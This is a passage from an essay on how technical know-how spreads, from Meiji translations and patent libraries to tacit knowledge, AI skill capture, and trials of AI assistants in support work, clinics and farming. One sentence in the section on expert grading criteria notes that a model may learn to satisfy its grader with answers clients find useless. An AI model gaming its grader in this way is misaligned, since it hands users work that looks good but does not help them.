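The two studies are compatible on the main question because they make different comparisons. Braguinsky compares firms within one industry, all of which could buy the same books, so the books could not have caused the differences between them. Juhász and colleagues compare whole industries, so they can't see that some mills had better engineers than others. Their result also holds when textiles are excluded, so it doesn't depend on how we interpret the cotton mills. Both studies put the turning point in the late 1880s, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether books or engineers mattered more.

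The cotton story weakens the case for books in Japanese specifically. Many of the best mill engineers had graduated from the Imperial College of Engineering, where teachers lectured in English and students used British manuals, and most of them had spent time in England. These engineers did not need translations, but their workers did, and several large mills ran training schools that taught from translated Platt Brothers catalogues and instructions. Translation seems to have mattered most for the people who carried out an engineer's choices, and for industries too small to send anyone abroad.

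The studies disagree more about the state's role. Juhász and colleagues credit the government with the dictionaries and translations, while Braguinsky blames it for misguiding the mills. The government also founded the college that trained the engineers. Both views can be right, because it did well when it paid for things everyone could use and badly when it chose the machines and power source for particular mills.

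### Who subscribed to the Encyclopédie

Eighteenth-century France had plenty of technical books in French, so differences between its cities depended more on who read them. The *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert set out the scientific and technical knowledge of the day in dozens of volumes. The cheap edition of 1777–79 still cost a carpenter about 26 weeks' wages. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of where the sets were sold, and *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) matches that list to population figures for 193 French cities.

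Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers typically grew by about 67 per cent and those without by about 30 per cent. Large cities were more likely to have at least one subscriber, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer also compared cities of similar size, and in some tests they accounted for location too. In these comparisons, cities with subscribers ended the period roughly 16 to 28 per cent larger. For 1700–1750, before French industry took off, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Places where more people could read were richer but did not grow faster, and total book sales did not predict growth either.

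In a survey of about 14,000 French firms from the 1840s, firms in places that had had many subscribers to the Encyclopédie were more productive in industries with many new British patents, but not in older industries. A general advantage such as wealth would probably have helped both, so the pattern suggests that the subscribers' knowledge helped firms adopt new techniques.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer take subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* as a sign of where technically curious people already lived, not as the cause of the growth. Their study is therefore evidence about readers, and it fits well with what happened in the cotton mills. Written technique was most useful where a few people understood it well enough to act on it, and basic literacy in the rest of the population was no substitute for those few.

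### When a patent library opened

The cleanest test of access comes from the United States, where the texts, the language and the law were the same everywhere and only the distance to the documents changed. Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search complete patents had to visit Washington or one of a few patent libraries. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, mostly in the industrial Midwest and on the East Coast. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997.

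Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas around 45 of the new patent libraries with those around 267 other libraries in the same states that already held government documents. They counted patents by inventors within 15 miles of each library for five years before and after each opening. Patenting had followed similar trends in the two groups before the openings. Afterwards, it rose near the new patent libraries by about 3.2 patents a year per 100,000 people, or 18 per cent. Other estimates ranged from 8 to 20 per cent. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, about as far as most people would drive to a library.

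Libraries had to apply to become patent libraries, so some might have applied because local invention was about to increase. That would explain the result only if librarians had predicted the right year. The order of openings doesn't suggest such foresight, since Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco did. The new patents were no worse than earlier ones, and most of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country, as we would expect if inventors were picking up distant ideas.

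The effect was strongest in chemistry, where a patent usually has to state exactly what the substance is. In other fields, lawyers often draft patents so vaguely that a reader learns little. Even in chemistry, patents were not always enough. Braguinsky notes that after the First World War, American dye makers had full access to German patents but could not catch up with German producers until Du Pont recruited leading German chemists. A patent library helps people who can already invent to invent more, but the dye makers were trying to build an industry they did not yet know how to run, and some of the know-how they lacked had never been written down.

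### AI as translator and explainer

In the cost formula, AI mainly reduces W, the cost of translating one text. Ishikawa waited a year for a document that a language model could now translate in minutes. When W is high, a translation is worth making only if many people will buy it. With the illustrative numbers above and an existing vocabulary, translating a manual for a single reader costs 101, but only 2 if AI cuts W from 100 to 1. A workshop owner can then have a manual translated for one machine, which no publisher would have done. Small languages could gain the most, because publishers had the least reason to serve them.

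F is harder to reduce. A model learns a language from text in that language, so it has the least to learn from when there are few technical books. It may have to borrow or invent terms, and it may not use the same ones each time. Japan's dictionaries were useful because every translator could adopt the same word. A ministry or an engineering society could do the same today by publishing a list of terms for models and people to follow. This would cost far less than the Meiji programme, but a company selling AI may not do it if the language has few paying customers.

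A reader who needs a translation cannot check it against the original. This matters most for details such as temperatures, tolerances and warnings, where a mistake is hard to notice if the translation reads fluently. Juhász and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence on how much a machine preserves when it rewrites a technical text. They had a generative AI model shorten British patents from 1853–1879, then repeated their analysis on the summaries. The link with Japanese export growth was 11.6 points a year, against 12.1 with the full text. The summaries evidently kept most of the technical vocabulary, but this does not show whether a mechanic could build anything from them.

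Patent libraries are the closest precedent for using AI in search, but the 18 per cent figure doesn't apply to AI. In a 2018 version of the study, Furman and colleagues report that the boost disappeared once the internet arrived, presumably because inventors no longer had to travel. Any gain from AI has to come from easing the difficulties that remained. An inventor may not know what another trade calls a device, or may find the patent and not understand it. Patent libraries employed trained staff to help with searches. A language model can do much of that work at any hour and explain what it finds, although it can't recover details that a lawyer left out on purpose.

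Explanation on demand might also help more people use technical writing. Every reader of the *Encyclopédie* got the same article, and anyone who got stuck had to find someone to ask. A model can start from what the reader already knows and answer follow-up questions. If that works, a region might depend less on having a small technical elite. But the evidence from French cities is a reason for caution, because literacy by itself did little for growth. Trials with real users are needed to find out how much good advice people manage to act on.

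Ishikawa's record points to a different risk, which is advice that doesn't fit local conditions. Both bad recommendations could have been sound elsewhere, since water power suits places with steady rivers and the machines suited American cotton. Language models are trained on far more text about the conditions where most technical authors work than about workshops in poor countries. A user who doesn't know that fibre length matters won't mention it, and a model may recommend the wrong machine if it doesn't prompt for that detail.

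Japan's spinners discovered their mistakes because one company had taken advice from a different source and was visibly making money. If most firms in an industry consult the same few AI models, an error could spread as widely as Ishikawa's did, with fewer firms doing otherwise to reveal it. Firms that chose badly would still lose out to competitors, but only if some competitors had chosen differently.

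The mills' experience also suggests that the techniques easiest to copy will spread fastest with AI's help. Almost every new mill had ring-spinning machines within a few years, because a manager could copy an order. Learning to mix cotton took most of a decade, because every mill had to find out what worked with its own machines and fibre supply. AI can make copying an order almost effortless. It could also suggest which mix to try next, but somebody would still have to spin the yarn and see whether it broke.

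## Know-how that resists writing, and how machine learning captures some of it

Some of the knowledge that the American dye makers could not get from German patents was tacit. Michael Polanyi, who first put forward the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up in 1966 as "we know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how we do it. If much of a technique is like this, better translation and search will spread only the part that somebody has written down. Machine learning may spread some of the rest, because a model can learn a skill from examples.

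### The laser that would not work

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, the TEA laser, a new carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. But in *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two laboratories.

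Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with Collins explains that one of the main problems was the length of a wire. The laser needs a very short burst of current, which comes from a capacitor about the size of a car battery. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long to make the wires, so people who worked from one naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame that held the capacitor right next to the electrode. A longer lead has more inductance, so it resists changes in current more strongly. The length of the burst is roughly proportional to √(LC), where L is the circuit's inductance and C its capacitance, so four times the inductance makes the burst last twice as long. If the burst lasts too long, the current collapses into an arc and the laser fails.

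Even the successful builders understood the device poorly. One had four contradictory theories of how a later version worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to machine, but a second British group filed them roughly by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The people passing on the technique had stressed precision, which wasn't needed, and had left out a requirement that mattered.

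### Would more writing help?

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was studying tacit knowledge. He later concluded that his early work had mixed up three kinds of tacit knowledge, which usually occur together.

Relational tacit knowledge is know-how that people could state but haven't, either because they are keeping it secret or because it doesn't occur to them that anyone needs to hear it. Any particular piece of it could be written down with more effort. Physicists in the West took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. One of the Russian papers mentioned that the sapphire hung from a fine thread with a film of grease on it. An editorial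 in Nature recounts that the Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose. The original paper could have explained this trick in a sentence, as the editorial does, although the editorial presents it as know-how that only direct contact can pass on.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that relational knowledge isn't really tacit, since one person knows the thing explicitly and the other is ignorant of it. That is true of secrets but less so of the laser, because a laboratory could copy the metal frame, and teach others to build it, without knowing that inductance mattered. Nobody can write down every detail, and people may not know which ones matter. In the early 1970s one journal article gave scale drawings, photographs and even part numbers for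 a TEA laser, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that new techniques keep bringing new unstated know-how, so some of it always remains unwritten.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill in the body, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Here, writing can succeed without helping the learner. A rider who starts to tip has to steer towards the fall, and Polanyi worked out how sharply. In modern notation,

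1/r = g tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the turn, g is gravity, θ is the angle of lean and v is the speed. At twice the speed, a turn a quarter as sharp is enough. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and those who do can't calculate quickly enough to use it. Collins's example is cycling on the Moon, where the weaker gravity would make a bicycle topple about two and a half times more slowly and might give the rider time to follow instructions. A robot could use the formula on Earth. Writing down a somatic skill may therefore be more useful to engineers than to apprentices.

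Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and depends on context. Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book gives the rules of language and the know-how for cycling through traffic as examples. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge when a loaf is too imperfect to accept. He doubts that anyone will make this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. Taber disagrees, and argues that if people can detect the cues for what is appropriate, somebody could in principle codify those cues and program a machine to use them.

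Language models have made this dispute partly outdated. They use English idiomatically, although nobody has written out all its rules. This supports Taber's view that the cues exist and a machine can find them, but Collins was right that people would not manage to write them down.

### Learning without stated rules

Older software could do only what a programmer could spell out. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". Computers took over bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, where people could state the steps, but tasks that look much easier, such as recognising a chair, were hard to automate because nobody could say exactly how they did them.

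Machine learning avoids the need for a stated rule. Suppose a baker looks at photographs of dough and scores each from 0 to 1 for readiness. If xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is the baker's score and f is a model with adjustable numbers θ, training looks for the θ that minimises

Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

The baker never explains what ready dough looks like. A computer adjusts the model's parameters, θ, a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces the error, until the model's scores are close to the baker's. Whatever rule the model then applies is spread over those thousands or billions of numbers.

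But people still have to record the right things. A model could not have learned where to put the capacitor from any number of circuit diagrams, but it might have learned this from a few dozen photographs of working lasers. So whether AI can capture a skill depends less on whether experts can explain it than on whether anyone can record it or judge the results. Developers now capture skills in three main ways.

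### Records of experts at work

The easiest examples to collect come from work that experts are already doing. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) mentions transcripts, eye-tracking and data from fleets of self-driving cars. A developer records the situation, what the expert did and, where possible, how it turned out. Training then makes the model more likely to do what the expert did in similar situations, and the developer can give more weight to the responses that worked. The model can then suggest or take the next step in familiar cases, as AI assistants in call centres do when they propose a reply to a customer.

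This works badly when experts act on something that the record leaves out. A doctor may order tests because a patient looks grey, while the file contains only a temperature and a blood pressure. The model is then trained on identical records that led to different decisions, and can at best learn how often doctors ordered the tests. It also works badly for rare cases, which leave few records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think people keep an advantage there for now, for instance in diagnosing unusual diseases, but expect it to shrink as data accumulates and models learn to generalise from fewer examples.

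Collins and Thorne point to conversation as a different gap. They argue that scientists learn which papers to take seriously mostly by talking to each other in small groups, which language models can't join. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that rejected the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional and its author was a physics professor, but they all recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and something about the style was wrong. But many organisations now record and transcribe their meetings, and Collins and Thorne themselves expect models to learn from speech soon. They worry that nobody would control whose conversations the models learned from, whereas a scientific field is careful about whom it admits.

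They also say that language models have reached doctoral level at searching the literature but not at original thought. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 contradict the claim about original thought. Those results are weaker evidence of how well models can judge fringe science, because a computer can check a proof without any information about its author's reputation.

### Experts who write tasks and grading criteria

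Developers also pay experts to create examples. A lawyer might write a realistic task, supply a good answer and list the criteria for marking it, such as five points for noticing that a clause is unenforceable and minus three for citing a case that doesn't exist. The model then attempts the task many times. A grader, which is often another model, marks each attempt against the list, and a common training method compares the attempts with one another:

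advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts

If four attempts score 2, 4, 4 and 6, training makes answers like the one that scored 6 more likely and answers like the one that scored 2 less likely. The lawyer has to state what a good answer contains but not how to write one, which is much less than older software required. After training on enough tasks, the model can meet such criteria in similar new cases.

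The model learns nothing when all its attempts get the same score, so experts have to find tasks that it sometimes gets right. The more serious weakness is that answers get no credit for qualities missing from the list. Experts tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention, just as the laser builders did, and a model may learn to satisfy the grader with an answer that a client would find useless. Adding criteria helps but is laborious. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each.

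This has become a substantial business. In October 2025 Mercor, one of several companies that recruit experts for AI developers, said it was paying the experts more than $1.5 million a day, a rate of over $500 million a year.

### Demonstrations for robots

For manual skills, someone has to record movement. In one common arrangement, an operator moves a pair of lightweight robot arms and a second pair copies every motion. Cameras film the scene while a computer logs the position of each joint many times a second. A model then learns to predict the next movements from the images and current joint positions. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues used this method to teach robots tasks such as slotting a battery into a device and opening a small condiment cup. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robots succeeded at such tasks 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

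Small errors are harder to tolerate here than in a written answer. If a robot has a probability ε of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it completes T steps with probability

(1 − ε)^T

A robot with a 1 per cent chance of failure per step finishes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent of the time. Smaller mistakes also add up, because they take the robot into positions that no demonstration included. A skilled operator rarely drops a battery, so the recorded demonstrations contain few examples of how to pick one up again. Cameras also miss most of what a person's fingers feel.

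One remedy is to let the robot practise while a person steps in to correct it, so that the training data includes recoveries from mistakes. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots trained this way, and on their own successes and failures, had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The extra practice more than doubled hourly output on some of the hardest tasks. Two months earlier, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had listed folding laundry among the tasks that competent people do more reliably than machines. People may still be more reliable, but folding laundry is no longer a good example of a skill that robots can't learn. A mechanic's work is a harder test, because every repair is a little different and a mistake can be expensive.

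A robot's skill also depends on its hardware. A model trained with one arm and set of cameras may need new demonstrations before it works with another.

### Copying a skill without understanding it

A model that has learned from examples may be no better than a human expert at explaining what it does. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs call this "machine-tacit knowledge" in *Transformative AI and Firms*. Unlike a person's skill, it is easy to transfer, since anyone with access to the model's parameters can copy them to another computer. Experts also have limited time, which is why large organisations send them only the difficult cases, whereas a firm can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for.

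A technique can therefore spread widely while its epistemic base stays as narrow as before. Something like this happened when laboratories copied the capacitor's metal frame without a theory of inductance. The frame worked, but a builder who didn't know why could easily have spoiled a new design by moving the capacitor. Copied models have a similar weakness. If the original relies on an accidental feature of its training examples, every copy will fail in the same way when that feature is missing, and users may not know what to look for.

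A 1980s case that Chatterji and colleagues take from the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka illustrates what an explanation can add. Engineers at Matsushita were trying to build a home bread machine, but their dough kept baking unevenly. They X-rayed loaves kneaded by the machine and by a skilled baker but learned nothing useful. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, then spent months training with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed a distinctive way of stretching and twisting the dough. After another year of trials, the engineers built that motion into the machine.

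Today a company might record the baker's hands and train a robot on the recordings. That could be faster, and the robot might knead very well without anyone noticing the twist. But a robot is an expensive way to make bread at home. Once the engineers knew which part of the motion mattered, they could reproduce it in a household appliance, and later engineers could improve on it.

Still, a narrow base may hold back a model less than it held back older techniques. Mokyr argued that people who don't know why a method works have trouble adapting it. Developers can often adapt a model without any theory, by training it on examples from the new setting. This is an advantage where examples are easy to get, as in customer service. It helps much less in drug development, where each example may take years, or in any setting where the first failure is a disaster.

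Researchers can also run experiments on a model that they could not run on a craftsman. They can change one detail of the input thousands of times, or switch off parts of the model and see what it can no longer do. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that such interpretability work, which aims to make a model's inner workings understandable to people, can be a form of codification. If it succeeds, the model becomes a source of propositional knowledge as well as technique. But somebody has to pay for the explanation, and a firm whose model already works may see little reason to. In a 2026 conference talk also called *Transformative AI and Firms*, Talamàs warned managers against this "efficiency trap" of using AI without learning from it.

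### Who controls know-how once it can move

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and the people who have it can't pass it on quickly enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply his argument to firms and ask what happens if AI makes local knowledge transferable.

One of their examples is a café chain. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance, so the incentive to make it depends on how much of the benefit the manager can later bargain for. In their model of two cafés and a headquarters, the manager's return to a little more effort is

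⅓ × its value when everyone works together
\+ ⅙ × its value to the manager and headquarters alone
\+ ½ × its value to the manager alone

The last term counts only if the manager owns the café, because otherwise the manager has nothing to run after a dispute. While the knowledge stays in the manager's head, headquarters can't run the café without the manager either, so owning it would not make headquarters more willing to invest. The manager should therefore own the café.

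Suppose instead that AI can record what the manager knows and pass it on. Headquarters can now own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it. In the model, central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more valuable the effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the fraction of its value the manager could obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination makes the effort more than 60 per cent more valuable. Smaller gains may also be enough, since the condition ignores the extra effort headquarters would make. In a larger version of the model, the threshold doubles if headquarters can process information about only half of its cafés, so AI also favours central control by letting headquarters process more information.

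The evidence so far fits this argument but doesn't test it well. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software to schedule each store's dough mixing and baking, but that was an expert system, so it doesn't show what happens when AI captures tacit skill. The share of American retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017, before today's language models existed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept, however, that some decisions could move outwards if headquarters' knowledge became available to local managers. An independent garage with an excellent diagnostic model might rely less on a manufacturer's specialists, provided that the manufacturer didn't control the model.

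Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people may invest less in their skills if control moves to the centre. Their formula also suggests a reason for workers to withhold what they already know, though they don't discuss this. Once headquarters has a copy of the manager's knowledge and owns the café, the term with the largest weight disappears. A manager who expects this would benefit from keeping the most valuable details out of the record.

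The laser laboratories behaved similarly. British universities saw one another as rivals, and their scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The visitors seldom knew what they had failed to ask. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one, so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others. Workers may likewise reveal more if they have some security, such as a guaranteed job or a share of the model's earnings.

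How easily people can withhold their know-how depends on how the developer collects it. A driver whose vehicle logs every movement has little choice. An expert who writes grading criteria can leave out the most important one, and the developer may never notice. But an expert who refuses to take part gains little if colleagues accept the work, because the model will learn the skill from them anyway. Each expert therefore has a reason to sell, even at a price far below what the profession would lose.

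## Trials of whether AI passes know-how to people who lack it

Once a model has captured some of the experts' skill, it could help other people in several ways. They may do better work while they use it, which we can call assistance. They may also learn from it and keep some of the improvement when they work without it. Or the model may do the task alone, so that the skill gets used although nobody new has acquired it. Researchers can measure assistance and learning by comparing people who get the tool with similar people who don't:

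assistance = users' results with the tool − the others' results

learning = users' results with the tool switched off − the others' results

A calculator helps most people a lot but teaches them very little. Most trials measure only how much a tool helps people, so they can't show whether anyone has acquired a skill. Measuring how well the tool does alone requires testing it without a user.

### Customer support

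The best evidence of learning comes from a very old model. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines. Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The assistant's developer had trained it further on the company's past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. It linked to technical documents and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

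Agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour with the assistant. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more. The rate for the most skilled fifth didn't change significantly, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that other agents took eight to ten months to reach.

Managers tended to give the assistant first to agents who were already faster. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues based the 15 per cent figure on a comparison of each agent's change with the changes among agents who didn't have the assistant yet. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, but they had no records of its control group, so they used other agents for comparison.

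They also looked for signs that weaker agents had picked up the habits of the best ones. The similarity between strong and weak agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in meaning, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. The weaker agents may have been copying rather than learning, since agents who send the same suggestions will sound alike. The time savings are more informative. Agents saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which the model had seen often enough to learn from but many agents had not.

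Technical faults sometimes cut agents off from the assistant for minutes or hours, which made it possible to test whether they had learned from it. During these outages, their chats were 15 to 25 per cent shorter than before they had the assistant, and the reduction grew with the months they had spent using it. If they had merely been copying its suggestions, they should have returned to their old pace. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

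This suggests that agents learned, but the estimate is noisy because faults were rare. It is also larger than the 10 to 15 per cent that agents saved when the assistant was working, which is hard to explain by learning alone. Perhaps the chats during faults were easier. The data also don't show how many of those customers had their problems solved.

A larger randomised experiment found smaller benefits. For *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 fairly new customer-service agents for four weeks in early 2024. The agents handled returns, refunds and deliveries on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The assistant used the company's Qwen models to suggest a diagnosis and a next step. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster and finished chats 1.1 per cent faster, and customers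 rated them slightly higher. These agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so the estimated effects of using them were roughly four times as large. But customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 per cent of chats.

Alibaba already gave its agents a searchable library of standard replies and procedures, which may have left the assistant little to add about how to solve a problem. Weaker agents again gained the most. The best fifth got lower ratings than they would have without the assistant, and more of their customers came back for help. Taobao agents often handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect the assistant disrupted a way of working that had suited these agents.

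### Advice to small businesses

A support agent can send a suggested reply with one click, but a small-business owner who asks how to attract customers has to choose among several suggestions and then carry one out. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested this kind of advice with 640 owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from food stalls to car washes (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*). From May to November 2023, a random half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. Four fifths had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

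Otis and colleagues detected no average effect on revenue or profit. The adviser made results nearly 10 per cent worse for owners whose businesses were doing poorly at the start. It may have improved results by over 15 per cent for stronger owners, but that estimate is less certain. Both groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different parts of it to carry out.

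In customer support, by contrast, weaker workers gained the most. One likely reason is that an agent who sends a bad suggestion usually finds out within minutes, when the customer replies. A shopkeeper who cuts prices on a model's advice may not know for months whether it was a mistake, and by then other things have changed too. The support assistant had also been trained on the work of people who were good at that job in that company. GPT-4's only information about each shop came from its owner, so some of its advice may have fitted as badly as Ishikawa's did in the Japanese cotton mills.

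### Health workers

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a group from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Devex, a global development news outlet, reported that doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool.

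Reviewing notes is a risky way to judge a tool that helps people write better notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked for this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Twenty-one health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests showed which patients had malaria, anaemia or a urinary infection.

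After reading the model's comments, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, and they said the model had helped them give better care in 95 per cent of visits. Outside doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients found errors in 63 per cent of the original plans, and in about 16 percentage points fewer of the revised ones. But the doctors who had met the patients found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans and in only 0.9 points fewer of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

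The doctors on site were imperfect judges, since they failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection. The outside doctors had more training and may have been right to value the extra treatment the model recommended for high blood pressure. But the laboratory results don't favour the model either. After reading its comments, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

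A worker may also have missed a symptom or left it out of the notes, so the model couldn't consider it. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors', so most of the gap had a cause other than missing information.

### Choosing which advice to follow

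The Nigerian workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. The model's recommended changes to tests or prescriptions were about as likely to move a worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

A simple formula shows why this adds up to so little. Suppose that a fraction p of recommendations is helpful, and that users follow helpful ones with probability h and harmful ones with probability u. If a harmful one does as much damage as a helpful one does good, the net benefit per recommendation is

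p × h − (1 − p) × u

With p at one half and both probabilities at one third, the benefit is zero. It becomes positive if users choose better, as the stronger Kenyan owners apparently did, or if the advice improves. If p rises to 0.9 and users still follow a random third of the advice, the net benefit is about 0.27. A stronger model should therefore help even people who can't tell good advice from bad, as long as they follow enough of it.

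Clinicians followed too little of the tool's advice in a later trial at Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers a version of AI Consult that ran on GPT-4o. The officers, who are practitioners with a three-year diploma, saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts thought 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

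The tool improved the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans, at least as reviewers judged them from the records. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. These raw figures are misleading because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Clinicians with the tool saw 90 of 675 patients at one clinic and 1,088 of 1,489 at another. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

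The paper concludes that any benefit is probably modest. That is right in absolute terms, but 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would be a reduction of about a quarter, which would be well worthwhile. The trial was too small to show whether the tool has such an effect. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, so researchers would need more than 100,000 of them to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths. The tool cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

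Neither Penda study tested whether clinicians had learned anything, which would require taking the tool away. The Nigerian design comes closer, since each worker wrote 25 to 40 plans, drafting each one before seeing comments on it. If later first drafts were better than earlier ones, the workers may have learned from the comments, but ruling out improvement from practice alone would require a comparison group that got no comments.

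### Farmers

Farmers were getting advice by phone long before language models existed. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece, cites more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries, along with a meta-analysis in which such services raised crop yields overall. Some services had little effect, including text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso. An AI adviser could answer each farmer's own questions, but it is not yet known whether this raises yields further.

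Three large trials of AI advice to small farmers should help to show whether AI passes know-how to people who lack it. All three are listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 villages in Kenya. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria, where farmers got the advice in June 2026.

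The Kenyan researchers plan to measure what farmers know, which practices they adopt, and their yields and income, which should show where any failure occurs. If farmers know more but farm as before, the obstacle may be money or risk, which a better model would not remove. If they change their practices but yields stay the same, the advice itself is more likely to be the problem.

There is some evidence that farmers will listen to advice written by AI. PxD, an organisation that sends advice to farmers by phone, randomly assigned coffee growers to get weekly calls with advice written either by people or by AI. In preliminary results, farmers listened to slightly more of the AI-written calls. A farmer can listen to a whole call and change nothing, so this is weak evidence about whether the advice changes how they farm.

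### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Roughly half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The others had only the internet. The participants had no teacher because the researchers, who were mainly concerned about people misusing biology, wanted to see how far novices would get alone.

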